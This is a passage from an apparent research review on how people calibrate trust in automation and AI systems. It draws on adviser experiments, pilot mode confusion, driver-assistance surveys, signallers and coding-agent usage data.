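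The decision by 61% of participants in the first experiment to follow the adviser is harder to defend, because they had watched it give four wrong answers in a row. When a question has only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, since one can pick the opposite. Participants rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but most still followed it on a question they were unsure about, so low trust doesn't prevent people from relying on an adviser when they have nothing better to go on.

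### Why repeated use taught people so little

In the groups without feedback, participants could not judge an adviser by how often the adviser agreed with them, a clue people often have in ordinary life. They had been right on two of the four early questions and wrong on two, so helpful and unhelpful advisers alike agreed with them twice and disagreed twice. In earlier studies where people did learn an adviser's quality without feedback, such clues were available. One study used numerical estimates, where a wild guess is easy to spot, and in another people trusted advisers who confidently agreed with them. Jones and colleagues show that people learn little without feedback when those clues are missing, but not that they can never learn without it.

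Participants could also consider the adviser's arguments, which helped them with individual questions. In the third experiment's early conversations without feedback, advisers who disagreed with a participant persuaded them 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 48% of the time when arguing for a falsehood. But people who had resisted a false claim were no more suspicious of the same adviser later. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

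The invoice operator might likewise correct a payment that looks odd to her and treat it as a one-off, without lowering her estimate of the agent. Writing the correction down as a failure would at least keep it in the record.

Confidence gave participants who were right some protection against false arguments. Pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that someone 90% confident in an answer was about 17 percentage points more likely to be persuaded by a true argument than by a false one, compared with about one point for someone 50% confident. Confidence was still a poor guide to knowledge, since 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants who considered themselves more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade.

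Feedback also didn't help people work out why an adviser had failed. After the first experiment, the researchers asked participants how likely it was that the adviser had made honest errors, and how likely that someone had instructed it to mislead. Those with the unhelpful adviser rated both almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. They had learned that its answers were bad, but bad answers can result from either ignorance or deception, which require different precautions.

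### Trust before there is any record

People bring some trust to a system they have never used. A framework by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir (2015), which Lee summarises, attributes the level of this initial trust to a person's general tendency to trust automation, to circumstances such as workload and perceived risk, and to what the person has heard about the system or knows from similar ones. Lee also cites research by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who started with high trust, expecting automation to be perfect, stopped using it after it made errors.

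Jones and colleagues found that participants relied heavily on the adviser from the first conversation, and that this reliance changed mainly when feedback exposed errors. They had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on the adviser more as it proved reliable. In a fourth experiment with GPT-5 as the adviser, people whose adviser was equally likely to be right or wrong gave in to it in 74% of their first disagreements, on questions they had answered with high confidence.

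This figure mixes trust in the source with the effect of its arguments. The hints in the third experiment help roughly separate the two, because each was a single line stating what "the LLM Assistant" considered the correct answer, with no reasons. Among participants who got feedback, about 30% switched when they first saw a hint that contradicted them, compared with 61% to 74% in conversations under the same conditions. Much of what looks like initial trust in AI may therefore be a response to a fluent explanation. An operator who reads the agent's reasons for approving a payment should expect them to be persuasive whether or not the payment is correct.

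By contrast, people appear to learn whether a source's answers are usually right in much the same way whether or not it talks to them. With feedback, participants followed hints 25% of the time after four correct ones and 6% after four wrong ones. Without feedback, they followed them 19% and 16% of the time.

### Human advisers compared with AI

The fourth experiment also tested whether people treat human advisers the same way. Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online, with an average age of 37, and analysed the decisions of 263 of them. Some talked to GPT-5 and others to another participant, who was told to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone who made decisions got feedback, and the advisers were right on either all four early questions or two of them.

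Over all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. By the fifth, a good record led participants to follow GPT-5 more often, but had much less effect for human advisers. Participants followed GPT-5 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference small enough to be chance.

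An earlier study, *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2000), used simulated process-control experiments in which people could hand tasks to automation or to a human partner. Trust affected how people divided the work in both cases, but the relationship was weaker for human partners. Both studies suggest that people act more readily on their opinion of a machine than on their opinion of a person, perhaps because they expect the machine to behave the same way next time, which is a more reasonable expectation for a pump than for a language model.

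The human advisers in the newer experiment were also at a disadvantage, because they were ordinary participants who often didn't understand the answer they had to defend. Even when the answer was correct, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5, and their messages were a quarter as long. Poor explanations may have cancelled out the benefit of a good record. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Although 94% of those with GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, 53% of those with a human adviser also thought they had an AI. A comparison with human experts might give quite different results.

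### Learning to correct an AI's stated confidence

People can learn more about an adviser than whether it is good or bad overall. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people could learn to interpret an AI's confidence when it was systematically too high or too low.

Two hundred people recruited online took part in a session of about nine minutes. In each of 50 trials, they watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw the AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. They said whether the AI was right and found out immediately whether they had judged correctly. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so looking harder couldn't help. The AI was "right" half the time, and participants could do better than guessing only by learning how its confidence related to its accuracy.

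Li and Steyvers divided participants among four versions of the AI. The table gives the typical confidence of each version and how often participants judged it correctly.

| Version of the AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
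| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

An ideal judge could have reached 97%. Participants got most of the way to that figure with the first three versions, and those with the overconfident AI eventually did as well as those with the standard one. They accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at first and 19% by the last ten trials.

The reversed version was much harder, because high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The researchers counted participants as having learned it if their accuracy exceeded 60% in the last 20 trials. People seem to adjust more easily to a signal that is too strong or too weak than to one that points the wrong way. This may also be why so few of the students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment did the opposite of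 what the unhelpful adviser recommended.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which a person converts the AI's stated confidence c into a personal estimate v of the chance that it is right:

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w · log(c/(1 − c))

Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is the weight they give to the AI's confidence. For a reversed AI, w should be negative. After each answer, the person compares v with the result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and shifts both b and w in proportion to the difference. From participants' choices, the researchers estimated average starting values of 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w. With those values, a new participant would have given the AI a 65% chance of being right when it reported 50% confidence, so participants started out somewhat too trusting.

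Suppose the AI now reports 90% confidence. The same participant puts its chance of being right at 89%. With a learning rate of 0.18 for both b and w (the centre of the researchers' initial assumptions), a correct answer raises that estimate to 90% for the next time the AI is 90% confident, while a wrong answer lowers it to 76%. This asymmetry doesn't require a special dislike of failure, because someone who already expects a correct answer learns little from seeing one. The researchers' full model also allows people to learn at different rates from correct and wrong answers.

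### Feedback, task and the difference in results

The participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment learned well, while half of Jones and colleagues' groups showed no measurable learning. Feedback explains most of the difference, and Jones and colleagues' participants also learned when they received it. Li and Steyvers gave feedback after every trial and had no group without it, so their results don't show that people would correct an AI's confidence without feedback.

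Li and Steyvers's task was also easier. Participants had 50 trials instead of four, and in each they had to interpret a single number instead of a persuasive conversation. They had no opinion of their own to defend, and their only job was to judge the AI. The AI failed on half of the trials, so a typical participant saw about 25 failures. At the overall failure rate of 0.3% assumed for the invoice agent in spring, the operator would have to check more than 8,000 invoices to see that many.

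The operator would also get feedback more slowly. An underpaid supplier will complain within weeks, but an overpaid one may say nothing, so relying on complaints can miss overpayments. To get the kind of feedback that helped people in these experiments, she has to check payments herself, including ones nobody has complained about.

### From short sessions to everyday use

Every participant in these studies was new to the system, and most used it only briefly. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, people had five conversations in one sitting, averaging 1.2 minutes each, so they formed their view of the adviser in about six minutes. Months of use might make people more discerning, because they would run into more contradictions, or more complacent, as in the flight experiment. An experiment this short can't establish either effect.

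Participants in these experiments had little at stake. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for correct answers, and Li and Steyvers paid one cent per correct answer, up to 50 cents. Lee notes that her students knew their mistakes with the milk plant would have no real consequences, and contrasts them with professional rail operators, for whom a field study found predictability to be an important part of trust. People with more to lose might check more carefully, but they would often be busier.

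The choice of participants is another limit. The finding that people learned nothing without feedback comes entirely from students, since the older adults in the fourth experiment all received feedback. The earlier research has a related weakness. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, note that automation was once used by highly trained people in specific settings, and warn that results from those settings may not apply to consumer technology.

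The experiments differ most from real conditions in their failure rates, because the experimenters had to make failures common enough to study in a short session. The automation in the flight experiment missed at least one fault in eight, and the AI in the dot task was wrong half the time. If Li and Steyvers had used an AI that failed at the invoice agent's rate of 0.3%, 86% of their participants would have finished all 50 trials without seeing a failure.

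## Studies of what operators understand about their automation

The people in these experiments had known the system for minutes or hours. Professional operators have training and years of practice, so in principle they could predict how their automation will behave in conditions they have never met. Researchers have studied how well pilots, drivers and railway signallers can do this, and have begun to study the same ability in people who use language models.

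### Ways to measure a mental model

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people say and do. One version of the invoice agent compares only totals, so it misses errors that cancel out. The table shows five ways to find out whether the operator knows this.

| Method | What the researcher does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | Asks how well she understands the agent | Mistakes she doesn't know she is making |
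| Interview | Asks her to explain how the agent decides | Things she knows but can't put into words |
| Knowledge test | Asks whether the agent compares lines or totals | Whether she would remember this on a busy day |
| Prediction | Shows her an invoice with two cancelling errors and asks what the agent will do | Wrong beliefs about cases the researcher didn't choose |
| Simulation | Slips that invoice into a realistic day's work and watches her | The same, and it costs too much to do with many people |

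Self-ratings are the easiest of these to collect and the least informative. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after they tried to write out an explanation. A self-rating therefore measures someone's confidence that they understand a system more than it measures their knowledge of it.

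Prediction tests come closest to measuring the understanding an operator needs, but the score depends on which cases the researcher picks. If the agent fails on 0.3% of invoices, an operator who always predicts success will be right 99.7% of the time without any idea of how it works. A useful test has to include cases where operators who understand the agent well would make different predictions from those who don't.

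Knowledge tests also need an answer key. Manuals and engineers can usually supply one for a flight computer. But nobody can describe how a language model works in enough detail to mark most explanations right or wrong, so researchers mainly test whether people can predict what the model will do.

### Pilots and the flight computer

In the 1980s, airlines began to fly "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replaced many of the dials. The central computer in these aircraft, the flight management system, can follow a route that the pilots enter in advance, including the climbs and descents. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) reported a three-year study of crews who flew one of these aircraft, the Boeing 757, at two American airlines. Among pilots with more than a year on the 757, about 55% agreed that the automation still did things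 that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that the flight management system had modes and features they didn't understand.

Malfunctions seldom caused these surprises. Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, describes the equipment as highly reliable and working "as advertised". A computer can do what its designers intended and still surprise a pilot, so a record without malfunctions doesn't show that a system's users can predict what it will do.

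Nadine Sarter and David Woods asked Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to respond to the same two statements and to describe particular surprises. They published the survey in 1992 and reprinted it with later work in a NASA report (Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*). The 135 pilots who replied, out of 887, had flown the 737-300 for an average of 944 hours.

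| Pilots | Automation still surprises me | There are modes and features I don't understand |
|---|---|---|
| All who replied | 67% | 45% |
| Under 1,200 hours of line experience | 79% | 51% |
| No earlier glass cockpit | 72% | 54% |
| Earlier glass cockpit | 42% | 11% |

The last row covers only 19 pilots. The 15% response rate is a bigger problem, because pilots who had had a puzzling experience may have been more likely to reply. We therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how common such gaps were among all the airline's pilots.

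A larger survey in 1998, *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* by Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, had a similar weakness. It received 562 usable replies to 2,909 questionnaires from pilots of the 757 and 767. These pilots had far more experience, with an average of 2,657 hours on the two types. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 3.37 for the statement about surprises but only 2.48 for the one about modes they didn't understand. On average, then, the pilots thought they understood the modes but still reported surprises.

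Agreement with both statements fell as pilots gained hours in automated aircraft. They may have learned to predict the computer better, or they may have settled on the functions they knew and stopped encountering the others. A survey of attitudes can't distinguish these explanations, and Hutchins and colleagues concluded only that experience makes pilots more comfortable with automation. They also found a pattern of answers in which pilots reported surprises and modes they didn't understand, but believed that automation helped them stay ahead of the aircraft. Hutchins and colleagues connected this pattern with pilots who called the automation "magic" in interviews, meaning that it worked but they didn't know why.

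### Mode confusion

The descriptions that Sarter and Woods collected show pilots' misunderstandings more clearly than the ratings do. The largest group, 63 reports, concerned the modes that manage climbs and descents automatically. In 25 of these, pilots said they couldn't picture the path the computer had calculated, so they couldn't always anticipate or understand what the computer did to follow it.

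In one case, a crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and they didn't enter the new altitude in the computer. At the point where the display showed that the descent should begin, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. By the time the crew had worked out why, they were too high. The computer, which was following its rules throughout, then made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path.

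Another 28 reports described mode changes that no pilot had commanded. A mode is a setting that determines a system's goal, and mode confusion occurs when an operator is wrong about which mode is active or what it will do next. In the 737-300's "vertical speed" mode, the computer holds the rate of climb or descent the pilot has chosen. If that rate pushes the airspeed out of its target range, the computer automatically switches to "level change" mode, which protects the airspeed and can change the rate dramatically. A pilot who thinks vertical speed mode is still active will expect the old rate.

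A pilot can make this mistake because they don't know about the automatic switch or because they don't notice that it has happened. Training could help with the first problem, but the second calls for better displays. Sarter and Woods found evidence of both. Pilots had incomplete ideas of how the modes interacted, and the relevant information was scattered over several displays. In the 1998 survey, several pilots wrote in the margin that they didn't always check the display that shows the active mode, even though they knew they should.

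A record is also weaker evidence when the system has several modes. A thousand hours in one mode may provide little evidence about another, and a system with ten modes has up to 90 possible transitions from one mode to another.

Even a correct mental model can go out of date. Fifty-four reports concerned data entries that the software rejected, mostly because the airline was using three slightly different versions of it. A format that worked on one aircraft produced an "invalid entry" message on another, often when the pilots were short of time. This sometimes contributed to an aircraft missing its assigned altitude.

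### Why rare modes stay unlearned

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews during 15 simulator sessions as they trained for the 737-300. Most crews learned the basic operations in the first three sessions. In the last three, their mistakes and questions were about how the parts of the system worked together. A pilot could describe what the automatic throttles do during a normal takeoff but struggle to apply this to an aborted one. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, meaning knowledge that someone has but can't use when a new situation requires it.

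The course mainly taught what Sarter and Woods call "recipes", the steps for particular tasks. They expected many gaps in pilots' understanding to remain after ordinary flying, partly because pilots can't safely try out some features with passengers aboard. Pilots also miss some situations by chance. If a flight lasts two hours on average, 944 hours is about 470 flights, and 39% of pilots who had flown that many would never have met a situation that arises once in 500 flights.

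Pilots can also avoid the functions they don't understand. When the flight management system became confusing, they often switched to simpler modes controlled from a separate panel. This is a sensible response in the air, but it removes the reason to find out what went wrong. The flight ends normally and adds to a record that looks like evidence that the pilots have mastered the system.

A gap in understanding isn't necessarily dangerous. In 14 reports, pilots mentioned features they rarely used and didn't understand, such as one for arriving at a point at a set time, and said these features weren't critically important, which may be true. A gap is more dangerous when it concerns something that rarely comes up but matters a great deal when it does, such as how the automatic throttles behave in an aborted takeoff.

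Sarter and Woods tested for such gaps directly by having 20 experienced pilots fly a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. They built the problem areas from the survey into the flight. For example, they cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. If this happens above 1,500 feet, the aircraft continues at its current rate of descent. The guidance bars disappear from the main display, but the warning flag appears only on a standby instrument. They also asked the pilots questions during quiet phases, such as what would happen if the automatic throttles failed during the descent.

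The pilots managed standard tasks, but the simulation exposed various gaps in their knowledge that could affect them in unusual situations with little time to think. The researchers chose events they already knew caused trouble. The experiment is therefore good evidence that experienced pilots can have serious gaps, but it doesn't show how often a real flight would expose one.

### Drivers who forget limits they never meet

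Most drivers get no formal training in their car's automation. In 2013, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems tested how an initial description of adaptive cruise control affects what drivers later believe about it. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows to keep a distance from the car in front. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so drivers sometimes have to take over.

Beggiato and Krems divided 51 people into three groups. One group read a correct description of the system, one read a description that left out its problems, and one read a description that included problems the system didn't have. Everyone then drove with the same system three times within six weeks, on the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway.

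With use, the mental models of all three groups became more like that of the group with the correct description. Drivers learned about problems they met, and problems they had read about but never met tended to fade from their mental models.

Such forgetting is useful when the problem doesn't exist, but drivers can also forget a real but rare problem, because an uneventful drive feels the same in both cases. Suppose a driver is 90% sure that her car has a limit that shows up on one drive in a thousand. Three clean drives should leave her almost as sure as before, so if she stops thinking about the limit after them, she has forgotten it with very little evidence against it.

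Trust grew steadily among drivers given the correct description. It also grew among those who had read about problems that didn't exist, though from a lower starting point. Among drivers given the incomplete description, it fell and didn't recover. A manufacturer that plays down a system's limits may therefore lose the trust it wanted to protect, at least if drivers encounter those limits early.

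Surveys suggest that many car owners never learned what their car's automation does, or have forgotten. In 2018, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, reported on owners of recent cars with driver assistance. Nearly 80% of those with blind-spot monitoring didn't know its limits or wrongly believed that it could reliably detect cyclists, pedestrians or vehicles passing at very high speed. Nearly 40% didn't know the limits of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, or confused the two.

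The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, surveyed about 600 regular users of systems that steer and control speed but require the driver to supervise. In the results, published in 2022, 53% of people who used General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Some of the difference may come from the designs, since Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. Saying yes also doesn't prove that drivers misunderstand the system, because they may know they must supervise it and be comfortable not doing so. Manufacturers have changed their systems since the survey, so these percentages may not describe today's owners.

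### Railway signallers and self-rated understanding

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied experienced British railway signallers at work. The signallers used Automated Route Setting, which sets the tracks for trains according to the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. It doesn't indicate which route it will set next, so signallers have to judge from experience when to step in.

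The researchers watched 21 signallers at eight workstations for 90 minutes each and coded their activity every five seconds. Every signaller had at least five years' experience with the system. They spent between 1% and 19% of their time intervening, even though those at the same workstation should have had almost identical traffic. Each signaller also rated 19 statements about the system, such as "I understand how ARS works" and "I trust ARS".

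Balfe and colleagues compared the eight signallers who intervened least with the five who intervened most, leaving out two who had faced significant disruption. The first group gave higher ratings for understanding how the system worked and why it made its decisions, and for overall trust. The two groups didn't clearly differ in how competent they thought the system was, although competence had been the main influence on trust in Muir and Moray's milk plant study. The researchers suggest that understanding may matter more in a safety-critical system, where high reliability is normal.

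A ceiling effect could produce the same pattern. If everyone agrees that a system is competent on an ordinary day, that opinion can't explain why some people intervene more than others, though it could still be the main reason they all use it.

The sample is also small. The researchers made 57 comparisons between groups, on 19 statements for each of three activities. About three would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and the researchers found nine that did. They happened to observe one signaller twice at the same workstation, and he or she intervened far more on one day than on the other, although both days ran smoothly. A single session may therefore not reveal a person's usual habits.

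The study did not test whether the signallers' understanding was correct. It shows that signallers who leave the automation alone feel they understand it and say they trust it. They may trust it because they understand it, or they may feel they understand it because it rarely gives them reason to interfere.

The signallers all agreed that the system performed well in normal running, but strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. They were also surer of what the system did than of why it made its decisions. Although they lacked a complete explanation of the system, they had a usable idea of when to watch it closely.

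### What one answer from a language model suggests about the next

A language model can attempt almost anything a user types, so users have to judge its limits over a much wider range of tasks than they would with route-setting software, which has one job. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that this versatility can create an illusion of universal competence. They also note that models state fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts.

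Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use what they have seen a model do to judge what else it can do. They showed participants a question and whether a person or a language model had answered it correctly, then asked whether the same person or model would answer a different question correctly. They collected nearly 19,000 judgements across 79 kinds of task. Software could predict the judgements because they followed regular patterns, which the researchers call the human generalisation function.

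They then used these patterns to work out which questions people would give to various models. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would give them.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a weak model can do 50 tasks out of 100, but its clumsy answers lead people to give it only 40, and it gets 39 right. A stronger model can do 85, but its impressive answers lead people to give it 95, and it gets 81 right. If a right answer gains $1 and a wrong one costs $10, the weak model earns $29 and the strong one loses $59. The weak model does better because people can more easily foresee which tasks it will fail and avoid giving it those.

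Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux proposed a reason for such mistakes. In their experiments, people judged AI by what humans find easy or hard, taking a failure on an easy task as strong evidence that an AI was bad in general and a success on a hard task as strong evidence that it was good. This is often reasonable with another person, since someone who can solve a difficult equation can almost certainly add. It works less well for a system whose abilities don't follow the human order of difficulty. If the invoice agent wrote a clear explanation of exchange-rate accounting, the operator might conclude that it must be able to convert a currency, though she has only seen it explain the accounting.

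In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, including Vafa and Mullainathan, asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time but often failed to apply them. In one example, a model correctly explained a rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. Examiners can judge a person's understanding from a few questions because people tend to misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. These results suggest that a few correct answers are much weaker evidence of understanding when they come from a language model.

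Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who read a language model's usual explanations overestimated how often its answers were correct, and that longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. Rewriting the explanations to match the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy. This is encouraging because it suggests that users can judge answers better if developers give them a better indication of the model's confidence.

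### Telling users about limits

The simplest remedy is to tell people where a system fails. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 members of the British public and an AI system that checks photographs for melanoma, a skin cancer. For each of 15 cases, participants saw a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was and a map of the image areas that had influenced the prediction. They rated how much they trusted the prediction and how accurate they thought it was.

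Everyone read a general introduction first. Beyond that, the researchers varied what participants learned:

- One group saw no examples of predictions.
- Three groups saw two examples each. These were both confident predictions, both unconfident ones or one of each.
- The last group saw one of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction even though the skin was the same.

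Participants in the last group noticed the message about limits, but they differed from the group that saw no examples only in their ratings of individual cases, and those differences were inconsistent. Overall trust in the system did not differ between the two groups once the researchers allowed for people's general tendency to trust AI. It also made no difference whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions.

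Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases participants saw mattered more than the introduction they read beforehand. Part of this result may come from how the study measured calibration, which was the distance between a participant's rating and a benchmark such as the AI's accuracy on the cases that participant saw. A participant who always answers 70% will be 5 points off if the AI was right on 75% of her cases and 15 points off if it was right on 55%, so her calibration depends on her cases even if she notices nothing about them. The set of cases explained about a third of the variation in these distances, and the introduction explained about 3%. For the ratings themselves, the cases explained 6% to 7% of the variation and the introduction about 5%, so the two mattered almost equally.

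Participants' calibration didn't visibly improve over the 15 cases, but they were never told the correct diagnoses. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people learned little about an AI adviser without feedback. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a warning could help someone who can later see it confirmed. The warning about rotated photographs was also hard to act on, because nothing in the cases showed participants which predictions it applied to.

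### Training and practice with failures

Training does more than a warning because people have to use the information. In 2022, the AAA Foundation reported that drivers who had owned a car with adaptive cruise control for six months understood the system better than at the start, but not as well as people who had received thorough training. Many owners still didn't realise that the system might not react to stationary objects in their lane. Drivers can easily go six months without an incident that would teach them this. The comparison doesn't show how long the benefit of training lasts, and Beggiato and Krems's results suggest that drivers would need reminders of the limits they never encounter.

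Training can also include deliberate failures. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with the help of an automatic system that diagnosed faults. During training, the system gave some participants wrong diagnoses. They later checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis than the other participants did. But their checking was still incomplete, and the training didn't reliably stop people from following wrong advice.

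The invoice operator's manager could do something similar by slipping a few faulty invoices into her work, with a safeguard to stop the payments. This would remind her that the agent can fail and show whether she catches its errors. But the manager can plant only the kinds of error he has thought of, and she may learn to look only for those. If she sees five planted errors in a month, she may also overestimate how often real ones occur, unless he tells her how many he planted.

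Sarter and Woods recommend that airlines continue training after pilots start to fly a new aircraft, explain how the whole system fits together, and let pilots follow up surprises that they or their colleagues have had. They didn't test these proposals. The last is attractive because it uses real events to find gaps in pilots' understanding that no instructor would have thought to cover, and other crews could learn from one crew's surprise without having to experience it themselves.

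### How much an operator needs to understand

All these remedies assume that operators would do better with more knowledge, but nobody can learn everything about a complex system. Hutchins and colleagues doubt that even the engineers who designed the 757's automatic flight functions could easily understand the full logic. Diagrams of it run to dozens of pages, and much of the detail covers conditions that rarely arise. The researchers think pilots should use simplified models, and pilots apparently do.

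On this view, an operator needs to know a system's limits rather than its workings. Balfe and colleagues suggest, for example, that the signallers may deal with the system's weakness by keeping in mind the situations in which they trust it and taking over or restricting it in the others. The invoice operator can likewise follow the rule of checking every foreign-currency invoice without knowing the agent's algorithm.

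Such a rule works only if the operator can tell when it applies. A signaller knows when trains are running late, and an invoice shows its currency. Limits that depend on the system's mode are harder to recognise, because the operator may have misread the setting. Some limits of AI models are harder still. In Kim and colleagues' tests, one model's failures clustered on arithmetic problems in which an area was 35, a number no user would have thought to watch for.

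Operators also have to remember even simple rules at the right moment. On the 737-300, the computer won't start a planned descent unless the pilots have selected a lower altitude on a separate panel. Pilots told Sarter and Woods that they sometimes forgot to do this and were surprised when the aircraft stayed level. A system that reminded them before the descent was due would rely less on their memory.

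When nobody knows where a system's limits are, the operator can still restrict it to the kinds of task she has checked. She might let the invoice agent pay domestic invoices in familiar formats and send everything else to a person. She needs a record of which kinds of invoice she has checked, but no theory of how the agent works. She gives up some of the agent's benefits, because it probably handles many of the other invoices correctly, and she would have to recheck those limits after each update.

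## Records of automated systems in everyday use

Logs and video from coding agents and partly automated cars cover weeks or months of use, unlike laboratory sessions, so they can show how people's checking of these systems changes with experience. Driverless taxis have a far longer record than any one operator could collect, which can help show whether a very large record is enough to establish how dependable a system is.

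### Supervising a coding agent

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. In the period studied, it asked permission before each action by default. Users could switch to automatic approval, and they could interrupt it at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. Among those with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full automatic approval. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from when it starts until it stops.)

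The simplest explanation is that people check less as they get used to the agent, like the volunteers who missed engine faults in the flight experiment. Anthropic prefers the explanation that people still supervise the agent but change how they do it. In this account, new users approve every action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

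The rise in interruptions only weakly supports Anthropic's reading. The Decoder, a news site, described the rise as slight. A typical session has about four turns, so if interruptions are independent, the chance of at least one in a session rises with experience from 19% to 31%. Experienced users would still let about two-thirds of such sessions run uninterrupted. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had all the help they needed. Because both trends are averages, they don't show that the same people approve more and interrupt more. Some experienced users may have stopped watching while others became more active.

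Users can also check the work after the agent has finished, which neither figure measures. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions, cites a study by Baumann and colleagues in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote remained in the final saved version. Developers evidently delete or rewrite much of the agents' code, though some of it may be working code they no longer wanted. The same paper cites Tang and colleagues, who found that developers leave some of the understanding and validating of code to the agent itself. The agent's check is weaker than a person's because an agent that misunderstood the task may misunderstand it again when it reviews the result.

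To choose between the two interpretations, researchers would need to know how many of the agent's errors new users miss and how many experienced users miss. Approval and interruption rates don't measure this, just as the invoice operator's log doesn't record the errors she stopped looking for.

### Other explanations for the trend

The figures might not reflect people changing, because at least four other things differ between a user's early sessions and the sessions of people who have reached 750 sessions.

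| Explanation | Effect on automatic approval | Effect on interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Some users quit | Those who stay may always have been more willing to approve automatically | Those who stay may always have interrupted more |
| Models improve | Later sessions need less checking | Probably fewer |
| Default settings | New users start with manual approval and may take time to change it | Users who approve each step have less need to interrupt |
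| Tasks get harder | Approving every step of a long task is tedious | More, because harder tasks need more human input |

The rise in automatic approval could come entirely from users quitting. Suppose 1,000 people start using the agent. Of these, 800 are cautious and use automatic approval in 10% of their sessions, while 200 are confident and use it in 60%, so the average is 20%. By session 750, only 80 of the cautious users and 120 of the confident ones remain, and the average has doubled to 40% although nobody has changed their behaviour.

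These numbers are invented, but the users with the most sessions on Anthropic's curve are unusual. The curve, published on 18 February 2026, covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day.

In a later report on its chatbot, Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when comparing people doing the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 after adding controls for country, model and type of use. These controls can rule out some differences between the groups, but they can't correct for the absence of people who left. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't observe those who signed up a year ago and no longer use Claude, and that those who stayed may be seeing better results.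 The hot stove effect implies that people who had bad luck early would be among the first to leave.

Novices seem more likely than other users to give up on a session when it runs into trouble. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, and counted a session as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The study didn't track whether they came back later.

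Following the same people over time ensures that a change in the average doesn't come from a change in who is being counted. *Evolving with AI* (2026) did this with two years of logs from programming tools made by JetBrains, using only devices with data for the whole period and comparing people who adopted AI with people who didn't. But these data can't show what happened to people who left during the two years, and the study measured how people write and edit code rather than how they supervise an agent.

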